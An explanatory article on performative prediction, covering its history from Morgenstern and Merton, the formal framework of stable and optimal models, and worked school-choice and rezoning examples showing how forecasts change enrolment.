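# Performative prediction: how predictive models change the populations they forecast, with school choice as a worked case

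## Predictions that change their own outcome

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a school district publishes a forecast that a popular school will be full in September. Some families who had planned to send a child there read the forecast, expect crowded classrooms and enrol elsewhere, so the school has empty seats in September. Publishing the forecast made it wrong, since the school might well have filled if the district had kept the forecast private.

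*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), defines performativity as the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-negating if making it lowers that chance. In the survey's example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the site displays it prominently and the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. In its example of a self-negating prediction, a traffic service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

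Deploying a model can change the outcome it predicts, even if the district publishes nothing. To deploy a model is to put it into use so that people or institutions act on its predictions. Suppose a model forecasts crowding at one school and the district moves a boundary to relieve it. Families reassigned by the change now decide whether to accept the new school, move house or go private, but the forecast was based on how families behaved under the old boundary.

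### Morgenstern's objection and Merton's bank

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote a founding work of game theory with John von Neumann, raised the problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. He wrote it at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was forecasting business conditions with what it called ABC curves, and he thought the enterprise hopeless. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, finds several arguments against forecasting in the book and notes that Morgenstern contradicted himself. Morgenstern argued that economic data were too heterogeneous, and the samples too small, for probability methods, and that the mechanisms behind prices were too irregular for prediction. He also argued that consumers form expectations in response to a forecast, and that their reactions then make it false.

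The last of these is the only one that involves performativity, and the only one that better data cannot fix. Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He gave the example of Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, so the guessing has no natural end. An economy involves far more than two people, which Morgenstern thought would make the problem worse.

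Morgenstern's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. A published forecast does alter the outcome, but this doesn't mean that the outcome always moves away from the forecast, or that no forecast could still be right after everyone had reacted to it.

Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the case in which the outcome moves toward the forecast. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals bankrupt the bank. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also points out a problem for anyone who tracks the accuracy of forecasts, since the person who started the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along.

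Merton's main subject was race in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left many of those workers with few job options except replacing strikers. To support this explanation over the unionists' own, Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

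Sociologists have since used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" more narrowly than people who study predictive models do. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) also requires that the people involved misunderstand what is going on and think their belief merely reflected reality. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count it. Performativity does not require this mistake, but it shares Biggs's counterfactual test, which asks whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different.

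Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a prediction influenced its outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the teacher may have spotted talent or may have produced the result by teaching that pupil better. Biggs explains that the cleanest way to separate the two is to pick some pupils at random, convince their teacher that they have unusual potential, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. Psychologists first did this in the 1960s. Teachers in later replications may have grown suspicious when researchers gave them lists of gifted children, so Biggs treats such experiments as giving a lower bound on the effect of belief. An enrolment forecast may also influence the outcome it predicts, and the forecast coming true in September isn't evidence that it had no influence.

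### A forecast that survives publication

Two papers published in 1954 gave a formal answer to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can produce a bandwagon effect or an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe these as shifts of votes toward the parties that lead in the polls and toward those that trail, respectively. Both 1954 papers distinguish a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody outside hears it, from a public one. They address whether a public prediction can change events and still come true.

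Scale the outcome y so that it lies between 0 and 1, and write ŷ for the published prediction. The response function R gives the outcome that each possible prediction would cause:

y = R(ŷ)

A published prediction ŷ comes true exactly when R(ŷ) = ŷ, that is, when ŷ is a fixed point of R. The proof that a fixed point exists uses the gap between outcome and prediction, R(ŷ) − ŷ.

1. Publish the lowest possible prediction, ŷ = 0. The outcome cannot fall below 0, so the gap is zero or positive.
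2. Publish the highest, ŷ = 1. The outcome cannot exceed 1, so the gap is zero or negative.
3. Suppose R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prediction produces only a small change in the outcome, with no jumps. Then the gap is continuous too.
4. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between. At that point, y* = R(y*).

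The fourth step is the intermediate value theorem from first-year calculus. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the same argument as a drawing exercise, in which a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil never lifts or leaves the square. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers several outcomes at once.

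The school has 500 places, and 500 children would enrol if the district published no forecast. Suppose the published forecast deters one family for every 4 pupils it predicts, so that a forecast of F pupils leads to an enrolment of 500 − F/4. A forecast of 500 would be correct if the district kept it private, but if the district publishes it, only 375 children enrol. A published forecast of 400 deters 100 families, so 400 children enrol and the forecast is correct. Dividing forecast and enrolment by 500 puts both on the scale from 0 to 1, where the relationship is R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ/4 and the fixed point is 0.8.

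Continuity is doing real work here. Imagine instead that families ignore any forecast below 450 but that 150 of them leave as soon as the forecast reaches 450. Every forecast below 450 produces an enrolment of 500, every forecast from 450 up produces 350, and no forecast comes true. (Families come in whole numbers, so strictly speaking every real response function has jumps. If each jump is a single family, some forecast will still land within a pupil or so of the outcome. It is the stampedes that cause trouble.)

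Grunberg and Modigliani were optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R to compute the correct public forecast, and R includes how far people will believe the forecast. In the school example, suppose only half of the families who would have been put off believe the district's forecast. Enrolment is then 500 − F/8, and the correct forecast rises from 400 to about 444. A district that misjudges its own credibility will publish the wrong forecast, even if it knows everything else about its families. Palacio-Vera notes that the correct public forecast may exist without the forecaster ever learning what it is.

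How much this matters depends on whom the forecast is about. In Palacio-Vera's own model, people choose between two actions and revise their expectations after each error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, while "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a prediction that everyone believes can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible, and the forecaster's only obstacle is credibility. Families choosing schools could plausibly be either. A parent who dreads crowding behaves like a hermit, while one who takes a school's popularity as a sign of quality behaves like a tracker.

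The 1954 result has two further limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies under uncertainty, where a forecast has to be statistically correct, and found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that a correct prediction exists but gave no efficient way to find one. Perdomo supplies such a method for a statistical notion of accuracy.

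A forecast can come true and still lead to a bad outcome. In Merton's bank example, suppose that when the predicted share of depositors who withdraw their money is ŷ, the share who actually do is R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³. This function is continuous and has three fixed points. If the forecast is that nobody will withdraw, nobody does. If the forecast is that half will, half do. If the forecast is that everybody will, everybody does and the bank fails. All three forecasts are perfectly accurate, but the outcomes are not equally good for the depositors.

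Two better-known ideas overlap with performativity. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because an admissions model counts the books in the home. The paper adds that performativity does not require manipulation, since drivers who follow a route planner only want to get home. The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people's expectations depend on the policy in force. In that case people respond to the change of policy, and they may do so even if nobody has announced or acted on a prediction.

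### What a predictive model assumes about people

Until recently, researchers in statistics and machine learning took little notice of this debate because of how they set up prediction problems.

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. Each case has features x, which are facts available in advance, and an outcome y. For a district planning next year's classes, a case might be a child about to start school. The features could be the distance from home to the local school and whether an older sibling already goes there. The outcome is 1 if the child enrols at that school and 0 if not. The model is a formula that turns features into a prediction, ŷ = f_θ(x), where θ is a set of adjustable numbers, such as the weight given to distance. Training means choosing θ so that the predictions fit the past cases as closely as possible.

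"Closely" needs a definition, and the loss provides it. Loss is the penalty for one wrong prediction. A common choice is the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Say the model gives three children probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of enrolling, and the first two enrol while the third does not. The losses are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, which average to about 0.097. Risk is this average taken over a whole population:

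Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D

Here z is one case (its features and outcome), ℓ is the loss, and E means the average. D is the distribution of cases in the population, or how common each combination of features and outcome is. Nobody can observe all of D, so training minimises the average loss on a sample of past cases and relies on the sample resembling the population.

In the standard formulation, D does not depend on θ, so choosing a different model leaves the population unchanged. This assumption is harmless for many tasks, such as reading postcodes off envelopes, where the model does not affect how people write digits. But it can fail immediately for the district. Suppose the district uses its model to redraw a boundary, and the second child's family responds by choosing a private school. The model still predicts 0.6, but the outcome is now 0, so the loss on that child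 rises from 0.16 to 0.36 and the average over the three children rises from 0.097 to 0.163. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that practitioners usually encounter this as "distribution shift", which means that the population no longer resembles the training data. The term covers changes from any cause, including those unrelated to the model. A formal framework that singled out shifts caused by the model itself did not appear until 2020.

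### How districts assign pupils

For decades the prevailing system enrolled each child in the public school nearest home. An attendance zone is the area whose children a school takes by default, and redrawing zones is a district's most direct way of moving pupils between schools. But families can move to another zone. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) models a town in which some families live in a neighbourhood they like less only because it comes with the school they want. Families can also opt out of the local public school, for instance by paying for a private one. An enrolment forecast for a zone is therefore partly a forecast of how many families will move in for the school and how many will turn it down.

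School choice makes the school a child attends depend less on where they live. Minnesota passed the first statewide open-enrolment law in the United States in 1988, and large cities including New York and Boston have built their own choice systems. Families submit a ranked list of schools. Public schools charge no fees, so districts need a rule other than price to decide who gets into popular ones. Each school has a capacity, the number of pupils it can take, and priorities, which order the applicants. For example, children with a sibling at the school might come first, followed by those who live within walking distance. Many children have the same priority, so districts break ties by lottery. Some draw one number per child and use it at every school, while others hold a separate draw for each school.

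Most centralised systems then combine lists, capacities, priorities and lottery numbers using the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every pupil applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, and each school again keeps the pupils with the highest priority from among the new applicants and those it already holds, which can mean rejecting someone it held before. The process stops when no rejected pupil has a school left to try.

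An example from Che and colleagues has three pupils and three schools with one seat each. Pupil 1 ranks B first, then A, then C. Pupils 2 and 3 rank A first, then B, then C. School A ranks the pupils 1, 3, 2 in order of priority, school B ranks them 2, 1, 3, and school C ranks them 1, 2, 3.

| Round | Applications | Seats held afterwards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B; 2 and 3 to A | A: 3; B: 1 | 2 |
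| 2 | 2 to B | A: 3; B: 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to A | A: 1; B: 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to B | A: 1; B: 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 to C | A: 1; B: 2; C: 3 | nobody |

Pupils 1 and 2 would both be happier if they swapped seats. The algorithm does not allow the swap because it respects priorities, and pupil 3, who also wants A, has higher priority there than pupil 2.

In return, districts get a system in which families gain nothing by misreporting their ranking. Because every seat is provisional until the end, a pupil rejected by one school has the same standing at the next as if they had applied there first. The older method that Boston used, immediate acceptance, lacks this property because it makes each round's admissions final. With the same three pupils, pupil 1 takes B in the first round and pupil 3 takes A. Pupil 2, rejected at A, finds B already full and ends up at C, despite having the highest priority at B.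 Pupil 2 would have got into B by falsely ranking it first. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of participants misreported their preferences under immediate acceptance. A family in such a system needs a forecast of where other families will apply before it can sensibly fill in the form, so a published forecast of demand directly changes how families rank schools.

Deferred acceptance removes that motive, but families may still react to forecasts. They may leave a school off their list if they think they have no chance there, or if the district limits how many schools they can name. With the same three pupils, suppose the district announces that school A will admit only the pupil at the top of its priority order, which is correct given the lists above. Pupil 3, who is second in A's order, sees no point in applying and leaves A off. Pupils 1 and 3 now apply to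 B first, and pupil 2 applies to A. B keeps pupil 1, and pupil 3 goes to C, the same seat as before. A admits pupil 2, who is last in its priority order, so the announcement is false. If pupil 2 also believes the announcement and drops A, all three apply to B first. B then keeps pupil 2, pupil 1 goes to A, and the announcement is true again.

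## A model judged on the population it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field with a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They kept the features, outcomes and losses of supervised learning and changed only the population D, which they let depend on the model.

### The distribution map and its sensitivity

D(θ) is the distribution of population data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and the distribution map is the rule that gives D(θ) for each θ. For a district, D(θ) would record how common each combination of distance, siblings and enrolment decision becomes once the district has used model θ to draw boundaries and hire teachers. The definition allows for any response by families. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the planner does not know the map. The planner can learn D(θ) for one model by deploying that model and collecting data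 afterwards.

If the map could do anything at all, deploying one model would tell the planner nothing about the next. Sensitivity limits how fast the population can change. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the ordinary distance between the two lists of parameters. W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each population is represented as a pile of earth, higher where cases are more common, W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. If a tenth of families end up living 2 km further from school and nobody else moves, the distance is 0.2 km.

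At the 500-place school, each extra pupil in the published forecast cut enrolment by a quarter of a pupil, so the sensitivity ε was 1/4. If 150 families instead leave as soon as the forecast reaches 450, no finite ε works, because forecasts of 449.9 and 450 are nearly identical but lead to enrolments 150 apart. In the standard setting, ε = 0 and every model produces the same population.

Jessica, in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, doubts that it is reasonable to assume a gradual response. Someone who applies a model's predictions may notice that an update clashes with their expectations, stop trusting the model and make all the decisions themselves. A small change in the model would then cause a large change in behaviour. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*,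 point to cutoffs, such as schools giving extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Two pupils with almost the same score can get very different treatment. Cutoffs seem less of a worry than distrust, which can affect everybody at once. If pupils' scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the threshold, and the population as a whole still shifts gradually.

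### Stable models and optimal models

Performative risk is a model's risk on the population that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data that score them. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A performatively stable model, θ_PS, minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ.
- A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

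The model θ_PS is stable if it fits the population it produces, D(θ_PS), at least as well as any other model would. A model is optimal if no other model does better when each is judged on the population it produces itself. By definition, the optimal model's performative risk is never higher than the stable model's, but in general neither property implies the other.

A stable model is the counterpart of the 1954 forecast that remains correct after it is published. That forecast was a single number, so if it came true, it had no error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a predictive model usually can't be perfect even when its predictions aren't published. A model with a handful of features will be wrong about many children, so a stable model still makes errors, and another model might produce a population on which it makes smaller ones.

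Once a district has deployed a model and families have responded, it can check whether the model is stable using data it already has. It fits the best model it can to those data, and if the new model predicts them no better than the deployed one, the deployed model is stable. The district can't check optimality this way, because its data come from the population under its current model and generally don't show what families would do under a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data the planner sees give no reason to change the model, even if a much better one exists.

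Sometimes there is no stable model. At the school where 150 families leave at once, no forecast comes true, but 449 is the best whole-number forecast because it has the smallest error, 51 pupils.

Farina and Perdomo show that a planner can regain stability by choosing at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. For common losses such as squared error, they can find mixtures as close to stable as desired, however people respond. In the example, suppose the district forecasts 449 in two years out of three and 450 in the third. Enrolment is then 500, 500 and 350. The best constant forecast in hindsight, 450, would have reduced the average squared error only from 5,067 to 5,000, so the mixture is nearly stable. But it is much less accurate than forecasting 449 every year, which gives an average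 squared error of 2,601.

A stable model can exist but be very hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one is PPAD-hard once the feedback is slightly too strong, so researchers expect no fast method to work in general.

### A two-group example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a school. Let X = +1 for a child with an older sibling at the school and X = −1 for a child without one, with equal numbers of each. The outcome Y is 1 if the child enrols. Suppose that

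P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

and that the model predicts 1/2 + θX, with squared loss. Here μ is the effect of having a sibling before the district uses any model, and εθ is what deployment adds. Take μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. With no model in use (θ = 0), 60% of sibling children and 40% of the others enrol. The district then sends staff to visit the families its model rates as likely to come, and the visits persuade some of them. For every 10 percentage points that a prediction moves away from 50%, actual enrolment moves 2 points the same way. The sensitivity of this map is exactly 0.2.

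1. Start with a population produced by some model φ. Let a = μ + εφ, so that a child enrols with probability 1/2 + aX. An event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 1/4 − a² here because X² = 1. The expected squared loss of model θ is this variance plus the squared gap between the true probability and the prediction, (a − θ)². Adding them gives Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − 2aθ + θ².
2. For the stable model, hold φ fixed and minimise over θ. The minimum is at θ = a = μ + εφ. A stable model reproduces itself, so set φ = θ and solve θ = μ + εθ. This gives θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125.
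3. For the optimal model, set φ = θ before minimising. The performative risk is PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². Its slope is zero where μ = (1 − 2ε)θ, which gives θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167.

A district that simply fits a model to its old data gets θ = μ = 0.1.

| Model | θ | Predicted enrolment, sibling children | Actual enrolment, sibling children | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
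| Fitted to old data | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right on average, but the optimal model has the lowest risk even though it overstates sibling enrolment by more than 3 points. The overstatement pushes enrolment further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes less uncertain and lowers risk by more than the added error raises it. If the district deployed the optimal model and refitted it to the resulting data, the refit would give 0.133, so a routine accuracy check would lead the district away from the lowest-risk model.

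The three models differ little in risk. Predicting 50% for everyone has a risk of 0.25, and the models reduce this by 0.0140, 0.0156 and 0.0167. If the staff had instead visited the families rated unlikely to come, the feedback would be negative, and ε might be −0.2. The stable and optimal values would then fall to 0.083 and 0.071, so the best model's predictions would be closer to 50% than the data suggest. The model fitted to old data would have a risk of 0.244 in use, compared with 0.240 on those data.

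Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best value. With predictions kept between 0 and 1, the example has L = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual gap is about 0.042. The bound is small when feedback is weak, but Kehrenberg and colleagues caution that the two points can lie far apart even for simple distribution maps.

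In practice the district has to estimate ε. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a more general version in which the average outcome for a person with given features is αf* + βh, where f* is a signal that no model affects, h is the deployed prediction, and α and β are their respective strengths. The stable prediction is αf*/(1 − β), and two consecutive retrainings are enough to estimate β. Starting from θ = 0, the district's first refit gives 0.1 and its second gives 0.12. The second change is a fifth of the first, so the feedback strength is 0.2 and the district can go directly to the stable value, 0.125. It could also compute the optimum, provided the response is in fact linear.

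### Learning and steering

Take φ as the model in use now and θ as a candidate to replace it. The performative risk of θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the candidate fits the present population, and reducing it is called learning. The bracket is the change in risk from moving the population, and making it negative is called steering. The equation holds for any model because the added term cancels. It is useful because it separates two reasons a model might predict well.

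In the example, let φ = 0, so the present population is the one that existed before any model. The learning term is then 1/4 − 2μθ + θ², and the steering term is −2εθ².

| Model | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data | 0.24000 | −0.00400 | 0.23600 |
| Stable | 0.24063 | −0.00625 | 0.23438 |
| Optimal | 0.24444 | −0.01111 | 0.23333 |

The optimal model fits the old population worst of the three, but its gain from steering exceeds its loss from the poorer fit. The model fitted to old data also steers the population, although nobody at the district intended it to. The split between fit and steering depends on the starting point. If a district already uses the stable model, switching to the optimal one worsens the fit to the present population by 0.0017 and gains 0.0028 from steering.

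In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call minimising the learning term alone "ex-ante" optimisation and minimising the whole sum "ex-post" optimisation. They give the example of a video platform that rewards creators for making consistent videos, because the audience for such videos is easier to predict. They also prove that a firm's gain from steering is limited by how far it can move people, so the gain depends on power as well as statistics. At the school, steering widens the enrolment gap between sibling children and the rest from 20 points to almost 27. This counts as an improvement under performative risk, which measures only prediction errors.

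### Relaxing the assumptions

Because D(θ) depends only on θ, deploying the same model always produces the same population, whatever the district did before. Real families have histories. A family that bought a house for its school zone doesn't sell it the day the boundary moves. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives this year's population from last year's population and the current model:

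d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

In one case, a fraction δ of the population responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was, so Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ). Stability then requires a pair, a population that no longer changes under the model and a model that fits that population best. The population's dependence on its past state can also keep retraining from converging in cases where it otherwise would.

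Which model looks best depends on how long families have had to adjust. Suppose δ = 1/2 at the school. In the first year the optimal model has a risk of 0.2389, worse than the 0.2380 of the model fitted to old data, because too few families have responded for its exaggerated predictions to help. In the second year its risk is lower, at 0.2361 against 0.2370. A district that judged its models after one year would therefore discard the better one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that adjustment may take hours for traffic and years for loan applicants.

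Populations also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. A housing estate opens, or the birth rate falls. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the population in round t as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is an outside population that ignores the model and α_t is its share. The stable and optimal models now drift, and the planner has to follow them. Suppose half of the school's families each year are newcomers who get no visits. If the sibling effect among newcomers is 0.1, the stable value of θ is 0.111, and if it rises to 0.2, the stable value rises to 0.167, although the other families respond to the model exactly as before. A larger outside share weakens the feedback but makes the target harder to follow if the outsiders are erratic. It can also spoil the estimate of feedback from two retrainings, since, as Hardt notes, the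 ratio of the two changes then mixes feedback with drift.

The original framework has a single deployer. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several deployers that shape the data at once. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each deployer's model is the best fit to the data that deployer sees. At a Nash equilibrium, no deployer could reduce its own performative risk by switching models while the others kept theirs. If the district and the city both forecast enrolment for the same children, and each supplies half of the feedback, the stable equilibrium is still 0.125 for both. The Nash equilibrium is 0.143, compared with an optimum of 0.167 for a lone deployer. As more forecasters share the same total feedback, the Nash value falls towards 0.125, because each has less influence over the outcome.

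Most families will see only a letter, a visit or a new boundary, although writing the population as a function of θ suggests that they react to the model's exact parameters. In a narrower variant called outcome performativity, people's features stay fixed and each person's outcome depends only on their own features and the prediction made about them, as in the sibling example. The planner then needs to know only how likely each outcome is for given features and a given prediction, which is much less than the whole distribution map. Even this can be hard to learn from past records. If the district's only model gave every sibling child a prediction of 60%, its records contain no sibling child with a prediction of 70%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list conditions that help, such as randomised predictions, and stress that the planner must have recorded the predictions.

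Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a district that offers extra support to pupils with a low predicted chance of graduating. This example fits the outcome-only variant as long as helping one pupil takes nothing away from another, but they point out that real schools have limited resources. Admission to an oversubscribed school breaks this condition because giving a seat to one child denies it to another.

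## Why a plan optimised against a fixed predictor fails

A district that redraws its school boundaries usually has a goal such as shorter bus rides, less crowding or a more even spread of pupils from poorer homes. Whether a new map achieves that goal depends on which families accept their assigned school, so the district needs to predict their choices. The obvious way to choose a map is to train a model of family choice on past records, use it to predict what families would do under each possible map, and pick the map with the best predicted result.

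The model in this recipe is a fixed predictor because the district trains it on past data and assumes it still holds while optimising against it. Let z be a plan, f(z) the choices the fixed predictor gives under that plan, and Y(z) the choices families would make after responding to the plan and to each other. Let C be the quantity the district wants to keep low, such as segregation. The district minimises C(z, f(z)), but the plan's actual result is C(z, Y(z)). As with performative risk, the decision helps to shape the population that determines its outcome.

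### Where the errors come from

The crudest fixed predictor leaves out families' response and assumes that every child attends the school for their address. This assumption is most harmful when some groups opt out more than others. Suppose a zone has 100 children from poorer homes and 100 from better-off ones, and 10 of the poorer children and 40 of the better-off children go elsewhere. The predicted intake is an even mix, but the school gets 90 poorer pupils and 60 better-off ones.

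A planner can add a model of choice and still treat the features that matter as fixed. Suppose the model predicts whether a family will accept a school from the journey time, the school's test scores and its mix of pupils. When the search moves an address into a new zone, it can recalculate the journey time, but the test scores and the mix still come from last year's records, even though the whole purpose of the plan may be to change the mix. The model then predicts how families would respond to the school as it was before the plan.

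Many choice models also assume that families decide independently. Suppose 300 families each have a 10% chance of leaving a school, so that 30 leave on average. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is √(300 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 5, and the number leaving is nearly always between 20 and 40. If they decide in groups of ten friends who stay or go together, the average is still 30 but the standard deviation is about 16, so the school could plausibly lose 60. The average changes too if each departure makes the next one more likely.

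The remaining error comes from the search, and it would arise even if families never responded to anything. Suppose a district compares ten maps that would all work equally well, and the model's error on each map is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The model is unbiased for every map, but the map with the best score is usually one on which the model was too optimistic. On average, the winner of ten scores 3.1 points better than it deserves, and the winner of a hundred scores 5.0 points better. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. (These figures assume that the errors are independent. Similar maps share much of their error, which makes the curse weaker than the number of maps suggests.)

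A model trained under the old boundaries probably makes larger errors about drastic changes than about small ones. The optimiser's curse can therefore lead the district to choose a worse map, whereas errors of equal size would only exaggerate the benefit of the winning map. Suppose ten modest maps would each cut segregation by 5 points, and the model's error on them has a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten drastic maps would each cut it by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The best modest map will score about 6.5 on average and the best drastic one about 8.6. The district will usually choose a drastic map, expect a cut of more than 8 points and get 4. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the planner expected beforehand, and moving the noisiest estimates the most. This deals with random error, but it doesn't correct a model that leaves out families' response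 altogether, because that model's errors are all in the same direction.

### A rezoned school

In an invented example, a school's zone contains 100 low-income pupils and 400 others. All the low-income pupils attend and 10% of the others go elsewhere, so the school has 100 low-income pupils out of 460, or 21.7%. The district then redraws the zone to contain 200 low-income pupils and 300 others. Its fixed predictor, trained on the old zone and with its features frozen, still predicts that 10% of the others will leave. The school would then have 200 low-income pupils out of 470, or 42.6%.

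Suppose, though, that the share of other families who leave, q, depends on the school's low-income share, s:

q = 0.10 + k(s − 0.217)

s = 200 / (200 + 300(1 − q))

With k = 0.5, the rate of leaving rises by half a percentage point for each point the low-income share rises above its old level. Families first react to the predicted share of 42.6%. Their departures raise the share, which leads more families to leave, and so on.

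| Round | Others who leave, k = 0.5 | Resulting low-income share | Others who leave, k = 2 | Resulting low-income share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | 10.0% | 42.6% | 10.0% | 42.6% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 45.6% | 51.6% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 46.1% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 46.1% | 100% | 100% |

With k = 0.5 the process settles quickly. About 22% of the others leave, so the school loses 67 of these pupils instead of the 30 the district expected, and the low-income share is about 46%. That share is less than 4 points from the prediction, so a district that checked only the share might conclude that its predictor had worked fairly well.

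With k = 2 the school tips, meaning that each departure prompts further departures until the whole group has gone. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a quadratic in s:

300k·s² − (470 + 65.2k)s + 200 = 0

For k = 0.5 the equation has a solution at s = 0.461, the value in the table. For k = 2 it has no real solution, so the school cannot stay mixed. The solution disappears when the slope k rises above about 1.27. With k = 1.2 the low-income share settles at 61%, and with k = 1.3 all the other students leave. Near the threshold, a small error in the estimated slope can therefore change the predicted outcome from a mixed school to an entirely low-income one.

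The district can't foresee this from its old records, because both slopes fit them perfectly. Whichever slope is true, the low-income share under the old zone was 21.7% and 10% of the others left. A district with many schools could estimate the slope by comparing schools with different shares, but its families have already sorted themselves. Those who care most about a school's mix have probably moved house or gone private, and the families still at high-share schools are the ones who mind least. The estimated slope may therefore be too low for the families a new boundary would reassign.

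Optimising against the fixed predictor can also reverse the ranking of plans. Suppose the district wants the school to have about 40% low-income pupils, and k = 2. A cautious plan would put 120 low-income pupils and 380 others in the zone. The fixed predictor predicts a low-income share of 26% for this plan, far from the target, so the district prefers a plan with 200 low-income pupils and 300 others. In practice, the cautious plan would settle at 30%, with about 278 of the others still at the school, while under the preferred plan all the others would leave.

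### The Winston-Salem study

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools in North Carolina has more than 50,000 pupils and had not significantly redrawn its boundaries since the 1990s. About two thirds of its elementary pupils attend their zoned school. The rest go to magnet schools, which offer special programmes, or to other schools in the district. Guan, Gillani and colleagues searched for elementary boundaries that would reduce segregation there, taking these choices into account, in *Contextual Stochastic Optimization for School Desegregation Policymaking* (2024). They describe an earlier project in San Francisco that drew its boundaries first and only afterwards estimated how families would choose.

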